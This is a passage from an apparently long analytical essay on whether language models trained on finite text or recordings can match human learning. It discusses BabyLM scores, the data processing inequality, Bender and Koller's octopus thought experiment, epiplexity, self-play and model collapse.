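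A less dramatic possibility is that producing talking creatures was never intractable. This fits Guerzhoy's criticism of the theorem better than doubting P ≠ NP does. A single success is also little evidence about intractability in the technical sense, because it doesn't show how the required computation grows as the problem gets larger.

Critics have a good answer to any attempt to draw a stronger conclusion from the argument. Evolution tried out enormous numbers of organisms over hundreds of millions of years, in a world that reacted to what they did, rather than learning from a fixed corpus. It also had no target. Ingenia has to match behaviour that people already show, whereas any creature that survived would have counted as a success for evolution, and human language is what one lineage ended up with. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* makes a related point about rules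 of thumb. If famous people usually win competitions, betting on the famous competitor is a good strategy, but that correlation does not help adaptation discover the strategy.

The child is a better example for those who think human-like behaviour is learnable, since a child learns it with a finite genome and a few years of experience. But that experience includes the results of the child's own actions, so the example doesn't prove that a fixed collection of text would be enough.

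### Models trained on a child's share of words

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has tested how much neural networks can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. In the fourth round, one English track allows under 100 million words of training data and the other under 10 million, and a new track covers English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The larger limit is about the number of words a 13-year-old may have encountered, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026).

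The comparison with children is loose. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first year resembled what children hear or read, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. The organisers raised the share of child-oriented text to 70% in the second year. Networks are also allowed to go through the data ten times. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that a thousand-word article read ten times is still one article but provides ten thousand words of exposure, so a network in the larger track may process a billion words. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the rules do not limit computation.

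*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) gives scores for the 100-million-word track. Its models learn how to split words into pieces during training, whereas most models use a fixed list of pieces. The table compares the paper's model with the highest average score to the organisers' baseline, which uses the design of OpenAI's GPT-2.

| Test | Chance | GPT-2 baseline | Learned word-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
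| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50.0 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| Further grammar and dialogue | 50.0 | 65.0 | 68.7 |
| Basic world knowledge (EWoK) | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Properties of things (COMPS) | 50.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 37.5 | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| Keeping track of objects | 20.0 | 16.9 | 22.3 |
| Average | 42.9 | 50.6 | 53.7 |

Each item in the grammar test is a pair of sentences that differ in one detail, and a model gets it right by giving the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Both models score far better than chance. A network with no built-in grammar can therefore learn a good deal of English syntax from a hundred million words, which counts against the view that children could learn it only if they were born with knowledge specific to language.

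On the four tests of knowledge and object tracking, both models score close to chance, and the baseline scores below chance on two. These are one group's models, so other entries may have done better, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* describes the tests of world knowledge and object tracking as noisier than the main grammar test. Still, the contrast is large. Models trained on trillions of words do much better on questions about the physical world, so text does contain that knowledge, but apparently too sparsely for networks like these to learn it from the number of words a child hears. A 13-year-old who has heard that many words has also spent years picking things up, dropping them and looking for them.

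## What text and recordings preserve of experience

People write down very little of what happens to them. They seldom mention dropping a cup, and few diaries record how heavy a spoon felt. So premise 3, that a finite dataset holds only a bounded part of the stream of experience, is true of any archive of text. How much this helps the argument depends on what a learner can work out from the part people did write down.

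### What one report loses

Let $X$ be a fact about the world, $Y$ a person's experience of it, and $Z$ what the person writes. If the fact can affect the text only through the experience, then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y).$$

The text $Z$ can't contain more information about the fact $X$ than the experience $Y$ did. This is the *data processing inequality*. Someone who knows $Y$ learns nothing more about $X$ from $Z$, so $Y$ and $Z$ together give exactly $I(X;Y)$ bits about $X$. The two together can't give less than $Z$ gives alone, which is $I(X;Z)$, so $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so a model that learns about $X$ only from the text can't have more information about $X$ than the text contains.

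Suppose the temperature on a given morning is equally likely to be 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 degrees Celsius, so that knowing it exactly takes three bits. A woman who steps outside can tell only whether it is freezing (0 or 5), chilly (10 or 15), mild (20 or 25) or hot (30 or 35), so her experience gives two bits. In her diary she writes "cold" if it was freezing or chilly and "warm" if it was mild or hot, which leaves one bit. Neither a reader nor a computer can work out from the word "cold" alone whether the morning was freezing or chilly.

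### What many reports restore

Now suppose seven people step outside on the same morning, and each has a different idea of cold. One says "cold" only at 0 degrees, the next at 5 or below, and so on up to someone who says it at 30 or below. If all seven say "cold", it is 0 degrees. If six do, it is 5 degrees, and if nobody does, it is 35. The number of "cold" reports gives all three bits of the temperature, although no single report contains more than one bit.

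The seven reports contain more than the woman with the diary felt. The inequality still holds because $Y$ is now the combined experience of seven people. An archive written by millions of people can therefore contain more about the world than any one of them experienced.

To work out the temperature from these reports, you need to know each person's threshold between "cold" and "warm". But even a reader who didn't know what the two words meant could use a year of reports to sort the days by temperature, because whenever one person says "cold", everyone with a higher threshold says it too. The reader wouldn't know which end of the order was the cold one, but a single remark about ice would be enough to tell.

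Seven reports contain more information than one only because the seven people draw the line at different temperatures. Text is therefore weakest on whatever nearly every writer leaves out, such as the gestures and hesitations that Birhane and McGann emphasise.

Maps are another example. Suppose town A is 3 km from B and 4 km from C, and B is 5 km from C. A fourth town, D, is 5 km from A, 4 km from B and 3 km from C. The four towns must form a rectangle, though none of the six distances shows this on its own. With 100 towns there are 4,950 distances, but 197 numbers are enough to fix the shape of the map, so it could still be recovered if many of the distances were missing or rough. The distances can't show which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. The true positions of three towns that don't lie on one line would settle both.

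The senses have maps of this kind. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT models written descriptions of pairs of stimuli, such as web colour codes. After three examples, the models rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair and compared them with data from people who had seen, heard or tasted the stimuli. The correlations reached 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and for colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments. For consonants, even the data from two halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.46.

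When software arranged the colours so that the distances between them matched GPT-4's similarity ratings, they formed the colour wheel. GPT-3's ratings of musical notes produced a spiral with one turn per octave. GPT-4 was also trained on images, but that probably doesn't explain its results, since it improved on the older models about as much for pitch and taste as for colour. A more serious problem is that the prompts identified colours by codes that state how much red, green and blue to mix, so the question already contained part of the answer. Marjieh and colleagues present their results as a lower bound on how much language contains about perception, which seems right for the relations between sensations.

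### The octopus and the sum

Someone who has never seen colours could know the whole colour wheel, including that orange lies between red and yellow, and still be unable to pick out an orange crayon, because they have never linked the word to the colour. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a link of this kind, between an expression and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate by it. They call the visible or audible side of language its *form*, and argue that a system trained only on form cannot in principle learn meaning.

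In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it can keep up small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" and A doesn't notice anything wrong. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

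Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a language model (LM) from 2019, a plea for help from someone being chased by a bear. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear and then run to the store. They also asked it to continue "Three plus five equals". Four of its five answers gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and none was correct. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

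That prediction is now only of historical interest. Guerzhoy contrasts it with the success of GPT-3, released the same year, and notes that researchers have since taught arithmetic even to small transformers. He suggests that GPT-2 may have been too small, or that a model may be able to learn something like a model of the world from text alone. Either way, Bender and Koller took GPT-2's failure to extract information from text as a sign that the text didn't contain it.

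Information can be missing from a text, like the ice on the road when a diarist wrote only "cold". It can also be present but hard to extract, like the contents of a long message encrypted with a short key. If any learner can recover the information using only the text, it was there. If a learner fails, the information may be missing, or the learner may not be good enough.

If the two islanders never discussed how to fight off a bear, the octopus could not learn it from them. But developers train language models on encyclopedias and survival guides as well as small talk. Bender and Koller reply that the quantity of text is irrelevant, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But only a learner that stores cases and never finds a rule would need to memorise them all.

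Arithmetic was also easy for a model to learn from form, because sums are about relations between numbers, and text can contain those relations completely. Rope and coconuts are physical objects, so the failed prediction about arithmetic leaves open whether a model could ever learn from text alone to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts.

### Photographs without captions

In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a system that learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. They then ask it how many dogs in a new picture are jumping. They admit that the test seems unfair but say that this is their point, because the form of English includes no information about which things a speaker might be referring to.

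*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that matches pictures with sentences without being given any examples of which belong together. It uses networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text. Each network represents items as points in a space with many dimensions, with similar items close together. The program groups the pictures into 30 clusters and the sentences into another 30, then looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the two patterns of similarity agree best. It then rotates one space onto the other, matches individual pictures with sentences, and repeats these two steps to improve the fit.

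The program was never given a picture paired with its caption, yet in a test it ranked only 15.4% of the captions above the right one on average, compared with 50% for random matching. It also sorted new photographs into ten named categories with 47.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%.

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, made the method much more reliable by combining several image networks and several text networks before matching. They tested 21 pairs of image and text networks, with five runs for each pair, and counted a run as a failure if more than 5% of captions ranked above the right one. Matching each pair separately failed in 68 of the 105 runs. The combined method never failed, and its average error was about 1%. Average accuracy at naming what was in a picture, over ten collections of images, rose from 10.9% to 19.6%.

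So text and unlabelled photographs do contain information about which words go with which things, and Bender and Koller's claim that they don't is too strong. But with an error of 1%, about 400 wrong captions in a collection of 40,000 still rank ahead of the right one, while a model trained on 400 million captioned images has an error of 0.06%. The texts were also descriptions of photographs, which follow what a camera sees more closely than most writing does, and nobody has used this method to count the jumping dogs in a photograph.

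Text and images may not match at all in their finer detail. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared the nearest neighbours that an image network and a text network pick for the same item. With 1,024 captioned pictures to choose from, the two networks shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million, they shared 0.8%, while two networks for the same medium still agreed. In a small collection, both networks match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the image network finds a car in the same pose, and the text network finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and images share broad categories but organise the details differently.

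Researchers disagree about whether better models will close this gap. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement had stopped rising with recent language models, and that richer captions didn't produce agreement on details. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that agreement still rises if the captions are clean and informative, though it stays well below that between two models of the same medium. According to *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), the mismatch comes from the data and so should persist at every scale.

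These measurements don't distinguish missing information from information that a network gives less weight. A text network that groups cars by make may still have stored their pose if the captions gave it. But captions usually omit pose, and then that information is lost, like the unreported rows of Sperling's grid.

### Smell, touch and movement

Photographs at least cover sight. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examines how much language contains about the other senses and about movement. Four models answered the same questionnaires that thousands of people had filled in, covering about 4,400 words. Seven of the 18 questions were about qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six asked how much people experience what the word names through a particular sense, such as a flower through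 smell, and five asked how much they experience it through actions with a particular part of the body.

People's ratings differ, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between individual people as their standard. The table gives the number of questions on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Type of question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
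|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the questions that people's ratings link to sight, and the strength of that link accounted for 70% of the variation in the improvement. It accounted for 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement on PaLM. This suggests that images helped, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. Gemini still did not meet the human standard on any of the questions about the senses.

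Other evidence on images is less favourable. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested models on sensory contrasts between words and found that those trained on images did no better than their text-only counterparts. BERT, an early text-only model, scored highest, at 72%.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) suggests that how closely language models match people depends heavily on how researchers ask. The researchers asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, and sorted the answers into types such as bodily experience, emotion and word association. People are very consistent in this task, with an estimated correlation of 0.97 between groups, but no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, and larger models were not reliably better. The models produced too many word associations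 and too few feelings. When the researchers asked directly how strongly nouns relate to colour, touch, emotion and so on, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better.

So the models had much of the information but didn't use it unless asked. Many of the 21 were also trained on images, so their ratings don't show how much of that information came from text. The results do show that when a model leaves something out, it is risky to infer that its training data left it out too.

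### What people blind from birth know about colour

People who have never seen can learn about colour only from what others tell them and from inference. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Judy Kim and colleagues (2019) asked blind and sighted people to sort animals by various features. The two groups largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture. They disagreed most about colour, even though sighted people find it the easiest feature to put into words. This suggests that the blind participants inferred what animals look like from other knowledge, for instance that an animal is a bird and so probably has feathers, rather than simply memorising descriptions.

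A later study by Kim and colleagues, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), found the same division within knowledge of colour. Blind participants had learned how colour works better than they had learned particular colours. They were less likely than sighted participants to say that bananas are yellow, but they agreed that two bananas probably have the same colour and two cars may not, and they gave similar explanations.

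This is evidence against the strong claim that nobody can understand colour without seeing it, but it is weaker evidence about language models. As *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* points out, blind people have hearing and touch, which give them a much richer experience than text does. They know what it is for a thing to have a surface, and can learn about colour as one more property of surfaces. But a language model has read far more sentences about bananas than any person has heard, so it is less likely to miss the arbitrary facts.

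### A camera on a child's head

Recordings should lose less than text, and several groups have tested how much by putting cameras on small children. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child, pairing frames with what people were saying at the time. Training brought the representations of a frame and its matching sentence closer together and pushed mismatched ones apart. The network then had to choose which of four pictures showed a given object, such as a ball. It did well on 22 categories from the child's surroundings and moderately well on 64 categories of unfamiliar pictures.

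*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) extended the method to about 500 hours of video from three children. Separate networks for each child all learned to connect words with objects, so the original result was not unique to one household.

The largest study so far, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. In a test on 60 common objects, its best network chose the right picture out of four 81.6% of the time. However, that network's visual part had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet images. Networks whose visual part had learned only from the children's videos scored far lower, though still above chance.

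Most of what people said while the camera was running did not refer to anything the child could see. Software judged that only 10% of the sentences did, and a check by human raters suggested about 16%. Training on only the sentences the software picked out raised the score to 88.8%, and removing them from the full collection lowered it sharply. So the recordings contain the links between words and things, but only in a small share of the material, and a learner needs good vision to find them.

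Children learn words without seeing a billion photographs from the internet. By their first birthday they have had more hours of experience than the video collection contains, yet they know few of the 60 words. During their second year, they learn these words much faster than the networks' scores rise with more data. Frank and colleagues suggest that children may inherit part of their vision or develop it before they learn words. Children may also use information that a camera misses, such as how the ball felt and what they were trying to do with it.

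Bender and Koller would add the attention of other people. They cite evidence that babies in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds when a Mandarin speaker played with them, but not when they watched Mandarin on television. The networks did learn from recordings, although the cameras mostly recorded people talking to a child. A record of interaction therefore seems to preserve some of what makes interaction useful, even for a learner that took no part in it.

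### Experience that resists words

Some of what datasets leave out may be impossible to put into words. In *Language models and the ineffable*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out that this is hard to test, because a researcher can examine a text-only model only by giving it text and reading its reply. A test therefore needs a question and a right answer that can both be stated in words, and a model could in principle have learned any such answer from text.

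Someone could write down the answer to any question on a written exam, which is a good reason to doubt that such an exam could prove that a model needs experience. But people may not have written that answer down. A text-only model will fail a question about a smell that people could describe but never do. What people describe also varies between cultures. English speakers name smells much less consistently than they name the things they see, while the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name both equally well. A Jahai archive would therefore contain more about smell than an English one of the same size.

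Faces are another of Trott's examples. Almost nobody can describe a face well enough for a stranger to recognise it, but a stranger can easily recognise it from a photograph, so this is a limitation of text, not of finite datasets in general.

Pain is harder to preserve, because no camera or microphone records it. Doctors use the McGill Pain Questionnaire, which asks patients to choose among groups of words. "Throbbing" is vague by itself, but next to "pulsing", "beating" and "flickering" it clearly describes a rhythm. A model could learn from text how these words relate, perhaps well enough to help with a diagnosis. A patient can also connect the words to the pain itself, which is absent from every dataset and from the mind of any doctor who has never had it.

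## Whether computation and action can add what the data lacked

Premise 4 assumes that a model has only its dataset to work from, like the reader of a diary that describes a morning just as "cold". A system might find out more by reasoning longer about the data it has, or by taking a new measurement, such as reading a thermometer.

Thinking longer about the same data seems to add no information. If a deterministic program turns data $X$ into $f(X)$, the entropy cannot increase, so $H(f(X))\le H(X)$, and the Kolmogorov complexity of the output exceeds that of the input by at most the length of the program plus a constant. This makes AlphaZero hard to explain. DeepMind gave the program the rules of chess and no human games, and it became stronger than any person by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules fit in a few hundred bytes and the training method is also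 short, yet the finished network has tens of millions of parameters. By both measures, training added almost no information.

### What a learner with limited time can find

An observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from AlphaZero. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, and a short program could find it by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. But Shannon estimated that there are about $10^{120}$ possible chess games, so nobody can run that program. A network that quickly recognises a weak position is valuable only because the exact calculation is infeasible.

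Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a limit $T$ on computing time. They consider every program $P$ that assigns probabilities to the possible datasets and runs within the limit, and choose the program $P^*$ that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of additional bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. *Epiplexity* is the length, $|P^*|$, of the program that minimizes their sum, and measures the structure that a learner with this much time can find. *Time-bounded entropy* is the second term for the same program, and measures what still looks random to that learner.

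If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it a million times, a program that treats the coin as fair needs a million bits to record the tosses. A program that states the bias is about 100 bits longer but needs only about 469,000 bits to record them, so its total is much smaller. The epiplexity is the length of this second program, which is very short, and the 469,000 bits are the time-bounded entropy. For text, the best program is much longer, because each rule of grammar or fact about the world that it includes takes some bits to state and saves more.

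Computation can also create apparent randomness. A cryptographic generator might stretch a secret seed of 256 bits into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, but to an observer without the time to search through the seeds it is close to a million. The epiplexity is almost zero, since such an observer finds no pattern to learn. (This assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody had proved when Finzi and colleagues wrote.)

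One way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network and add up how far its penalty on each new batch exceeds its final penalty. On random data the penalty never falls, and on very simple data it falls at once, so both totals are small. The total is large only when the penalty falls steadily over a long period. A stricter method usually gives figures several times lower but ranks datasets in much the same way.

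### Three paradoxes

With these measures, Finzi and colleagues try to resolve three conflicts between information theory and practice. One is that fixed steps can't create information in theory, which AlphaZero seems to contradict. For a cleaner test, they used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They trained networks to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the pattern is regular, and the networks soon predicted it perfectly. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel and collide, and the networks kept improving throughout training. The three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, but only rule 54 produced much epiplexity.

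Another paradox is that the order of data can matter, even though two messages contain the same total information in Shannon's theory whichever comes first. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final board first. Predicting the board from the moves requires following them, whereas predicting the moves from the board requires working out how a game could have led there. The board-first order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, a network that had learned from this order was much better at judging how far ahead one side was than one that had learned from the moves-first order.

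The paradox that matters most to critics is the claim that a predictor can only match the process that produced its data. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a detective story that names the criminal near the end. The author may have chosen the culprit first and planted the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the name has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version with rule 30, a cellular automaton. The generating program ran the rule forward for four steps and then deleted up to five of the 32 starting cells. To predict the result, a network had to infer the deleted cells, which the generating program never did. The networks learned to do this, although the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of deleted cells. A model trained on human writing is therefore not limited to the procedures its writers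 used.

More computing power can reduce the amount of structure there is to learn. Networks that had to predict rule 54 in a single jump of 64 steps learned more structure as their computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, networks that wrote out intermediate rows did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had learned to run the rule itself.

Epiplexity also bears on LeCun's comparison of a child's eyes with a model's library. Finzi and colleagues give a formula, based on published measurements of how networks improve with more data, for the epiplexity of large datasets. For a trillion tokens and unlimited computing power, it gives these approximate values:

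| Kind of data | Epiplexity, bits | Time-bounded entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 billion | 2.7 trillion |
| Small images, compressed into codes | 14 billion | 6.1 trillion |
| Video, compressed into codes | 7.5 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| Small images, as raw pixels | 5 billion | 3.3 trillion |

Text has by far the most learnable structure, or epiplexity, per token, while nearly all the information in pixels looks random to a network. So a child's eyes may receive more bytes than a library contains but no more learnable structure. The comparison is rough, because video tokens and text tokens differ greatly. The result also depends on what the learner is trying to predict, since compressing images into codes almost triples their epiplexity.

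Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure in data regardless of its content, so high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the data will help with a particular task. In the chess experiment, the data ordering with more epiplexity gave no advantage on puzzles that asked for the best move. The data processing inequality also still applies, since no amount of computation can supply a fact that doesn't follow from the data.

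### Games and proofs

Self-play works by turning slow calculation into quick judgement. In each position, AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search then looks ahead along those moves and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. After many games, training adjusts the network to predict what the search chose and who won. The improved network guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours this way.

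In mathematics, a proof checker can replace the opponent. A model generates proofs, the checker rejects those with errors, and training reinforces the steps that led to the rest. Silver and Sutton give the example of DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more. If one attempt in a million is correct, finding out which one narrows the possibilities by about 20 bits. The axioms already determined which attempt was correct, but the model had not worked out the answer and might never have done so without the checker. This kind of process can produce proofs that no person has written, so at least in mathematics, a model can do more than restate its training text.

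It is harder to say whether such a process could keep producing new things forever. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as *open-ended* if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product number $T$ after studying the first $t$. The products are novel if, however many the observer has studied, every product still to come is followed at some point by one with a higher expected error. In symbols, for every $t$ and every $T>t$ there is a $T'>T$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. They are learnable if studying more of them always reduces the expected error on those still to come.

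A television showing random static fails this test for open-endedness, because an observer who has learned that it is static sees nothing new. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it stays novel but still fails, because what the observer has already seen doesn't help predict what comes next. A metronome that ticks forever also fails. A stream can therefore continue forever without being open-ended, so critics who point out that human experience never stops haven't yet shown that people keep learning from it.

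Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and because people who studied its play improved. But its discoveries were all about Go. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, had a wider range, but its novelty levelled off after about a month. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette had already argued in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) that any finite dataset is incomplete and goes out of date, and that a fixed simulator has the same weakness because it offers only the kinds of experience its designers built into it. They proposed an outer loop in which the system keeps looking for new data outside its current dataset or simulator.

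### Training on a model's own text

We can check who won a game or whether a proof is valid, but ordinary text has no such test. A model that learns from its own text, with nothing to separate good text from bad, can only lose information about the world.

Suppose the word "viscosity" appears once in a 1,000-word text. A simple learner copies the word frequencies and uses them to generate 1,000 new words at random. The new text has a 37% chance of not containing "viscosity", and if it doesn't, a learner trained only on that text can never produce the word. If each new text trains the next learner, the chance that the word has disappeared after five rounds is about 73%.

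Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The rare material disappeared first. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original text in every round.

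Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers have no reason to throw the old data away. The simplest case is estimating an average. In each round, a learner draws a new sample centred on its latest estimate, and random error $e_n$ creeps in. If the new sample replaces the old data, the new estimate is the old one plus $e_n$. After $n$ rounds the errors have added up to a variance of $n\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each error, and this grows without limit. If the learner keeps all the samples, the new one makes up only $1/n$ of the data and moves the estimate by only $e_n/n$. The variance is then

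$$\sigma^2\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{n^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\sigma^2\approx1.64\,\sigma^2,$$

however many rounds there are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a result of this form for linear regression, and found that keeping the old data also prevented collapse in small language models and image generators.

Later work has narrowed the disagreement. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues analysed a regression problem in which a fixed share of the data is synthetic and slightly wrong. Even a share of 1% can eventually stop further data from helping, because the learner receives more of the same mistake along with the good data. This limits improvement, a much milder problem than the steady decay Shumailov and colleagues found. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues showed in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that selecting among synthetic examples can remove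 the problem, even if the selector is imperfect. Someone who picks the best of 1,024 answers can add up to ten bits of information that the model didn't supply. Synthetic data are now normally used in training, as the list of sources for Claude Fable 5.1 shows.

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg treat model collapse, the degradation of models trained on model output, as evidence that language models repeat patterns of words and don't reason. But collapse happens to any learner that replaces its evidence with a noisy copy, including a person copying a manuscript. It shows that unfiltered output is a poor substitute for data, but it doesn't show how the model produced that output.

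### What an experiment returns

Unlike all of this, a thermometer reading doesn't follow from anything the model already has. In the diary example, the word "cold" leaves four temperatures possible, and one reading supplies the missing two bits. The data processing inequality still holds, but it no longer limits the system to the information in the diary, because the reading doesn't come through the diary.

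Silver and Sutton base their proposal for an "era of experience" on this. They want agents to learn from rewards measured in the world, such as a patient's heart rate or a carbon dioxide level, instead of from people's opinions of the agents' answers. They point out that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have explained them in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by forming hypotheses and testing them.

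Hughes and colleagues agree that any system that surpasses people will have to create its own explanations and refine them against evidence. But evidence from the world comes slowly. A chemist who ran ten reactions a day would need 12,000 years to match the number of games AlphaZero played in nine hours. Simulators are faster, but their results only follow from what their designers already believed.

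### Beliefs that outrun the data

Felin and Holweg argue from the importance of experiments that humans have a lasting advantage over AI. In their view, AI systems and the related Bayesian theories of mind keep belief in proportion to the evidence, and so remain tied to the past. People can hold a belief that the evidence doesn't support, and new knowledge sometimes begins this way. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch a *data-belief asymmetry*.

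Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that it was impossible for people, because no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and the heaviest struggled to take off. The astronomer Simon Newcomb agreed, and Lord Kelvin wrote that he had not "the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896. After Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd in 1903, *The New York Times* estimated that success would take between one million and ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew nine weeks after that failure.

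Wilbur Wright described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". Felin and Holweg argue that this belief led the brothers to look for different data. LeConte had studied the weight of birds, while the Wrights watched how birds positioned their wings when they banked and turned. They divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and studied why earlier machines had failed at them. Having a theory gave them a reason to build a wind tunnel and take measurements that did not yet exist. They varied the shape and angle of the wings one at a time and found that Lilienthal's figures overestimated lift.

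Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything people had written by then. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would describe Galileo as deluded. It could assess the truth of his unpopular belief and the astrologers' popular one only by how often people had stated each.

Felin and Holweg's argument is serious, but it does not support premise 1. They emphasise how little language a child hears compared with what the child becomes able to do. They attribute the human advantage to theory and action rather than to richer input, so if they are right, a longer or more detailed recording of experience would not close the gap. A machine that could form and test theories might close it, and they allow that future systems may be able to do this.

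Felin and Holweg's account of belief is less convincing. They measure the strength of a belief by a person's readiness to act on it, but that readiness also depends on what the person stands to gain, so someone can act on an idea without thinking it probable. If an inventor gives flight a 2% chance, the tests cost $1,000, and a working aircraft would be worth $1 million, the tests are worth $20,000 on average, and a good Bayesian would run them. The evidence against flight was also weaker than Felin and Holweg suggest, since Lilienthal had made some 2,000 successful glides before the one that killed him.

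They admit that they chose a case in which the stubborn believers turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell in advance which believers are deluded. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines also believed against the evidence, and no amount of experimenting helped them. The Wrights differed in their method of testing, which does not require believing more than the data support.

The model of 1633 would also have had useful evidence in its library, including Galileo's reports of moons circling Jupiter and Johannes Kepler's tables, which predicted the positions of the planets much more accurately than older tables did. A system that only counted opinions would ignore this evidence, but a learner that has to predict observations does better with the theory that fits them, however few people hold it. The thought experiment assumes that training on text does not produce that kind of learner,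 which is an empirical question. The thought experiment is right that such a model could not have built a telescope to check.

### Machines that run experiments

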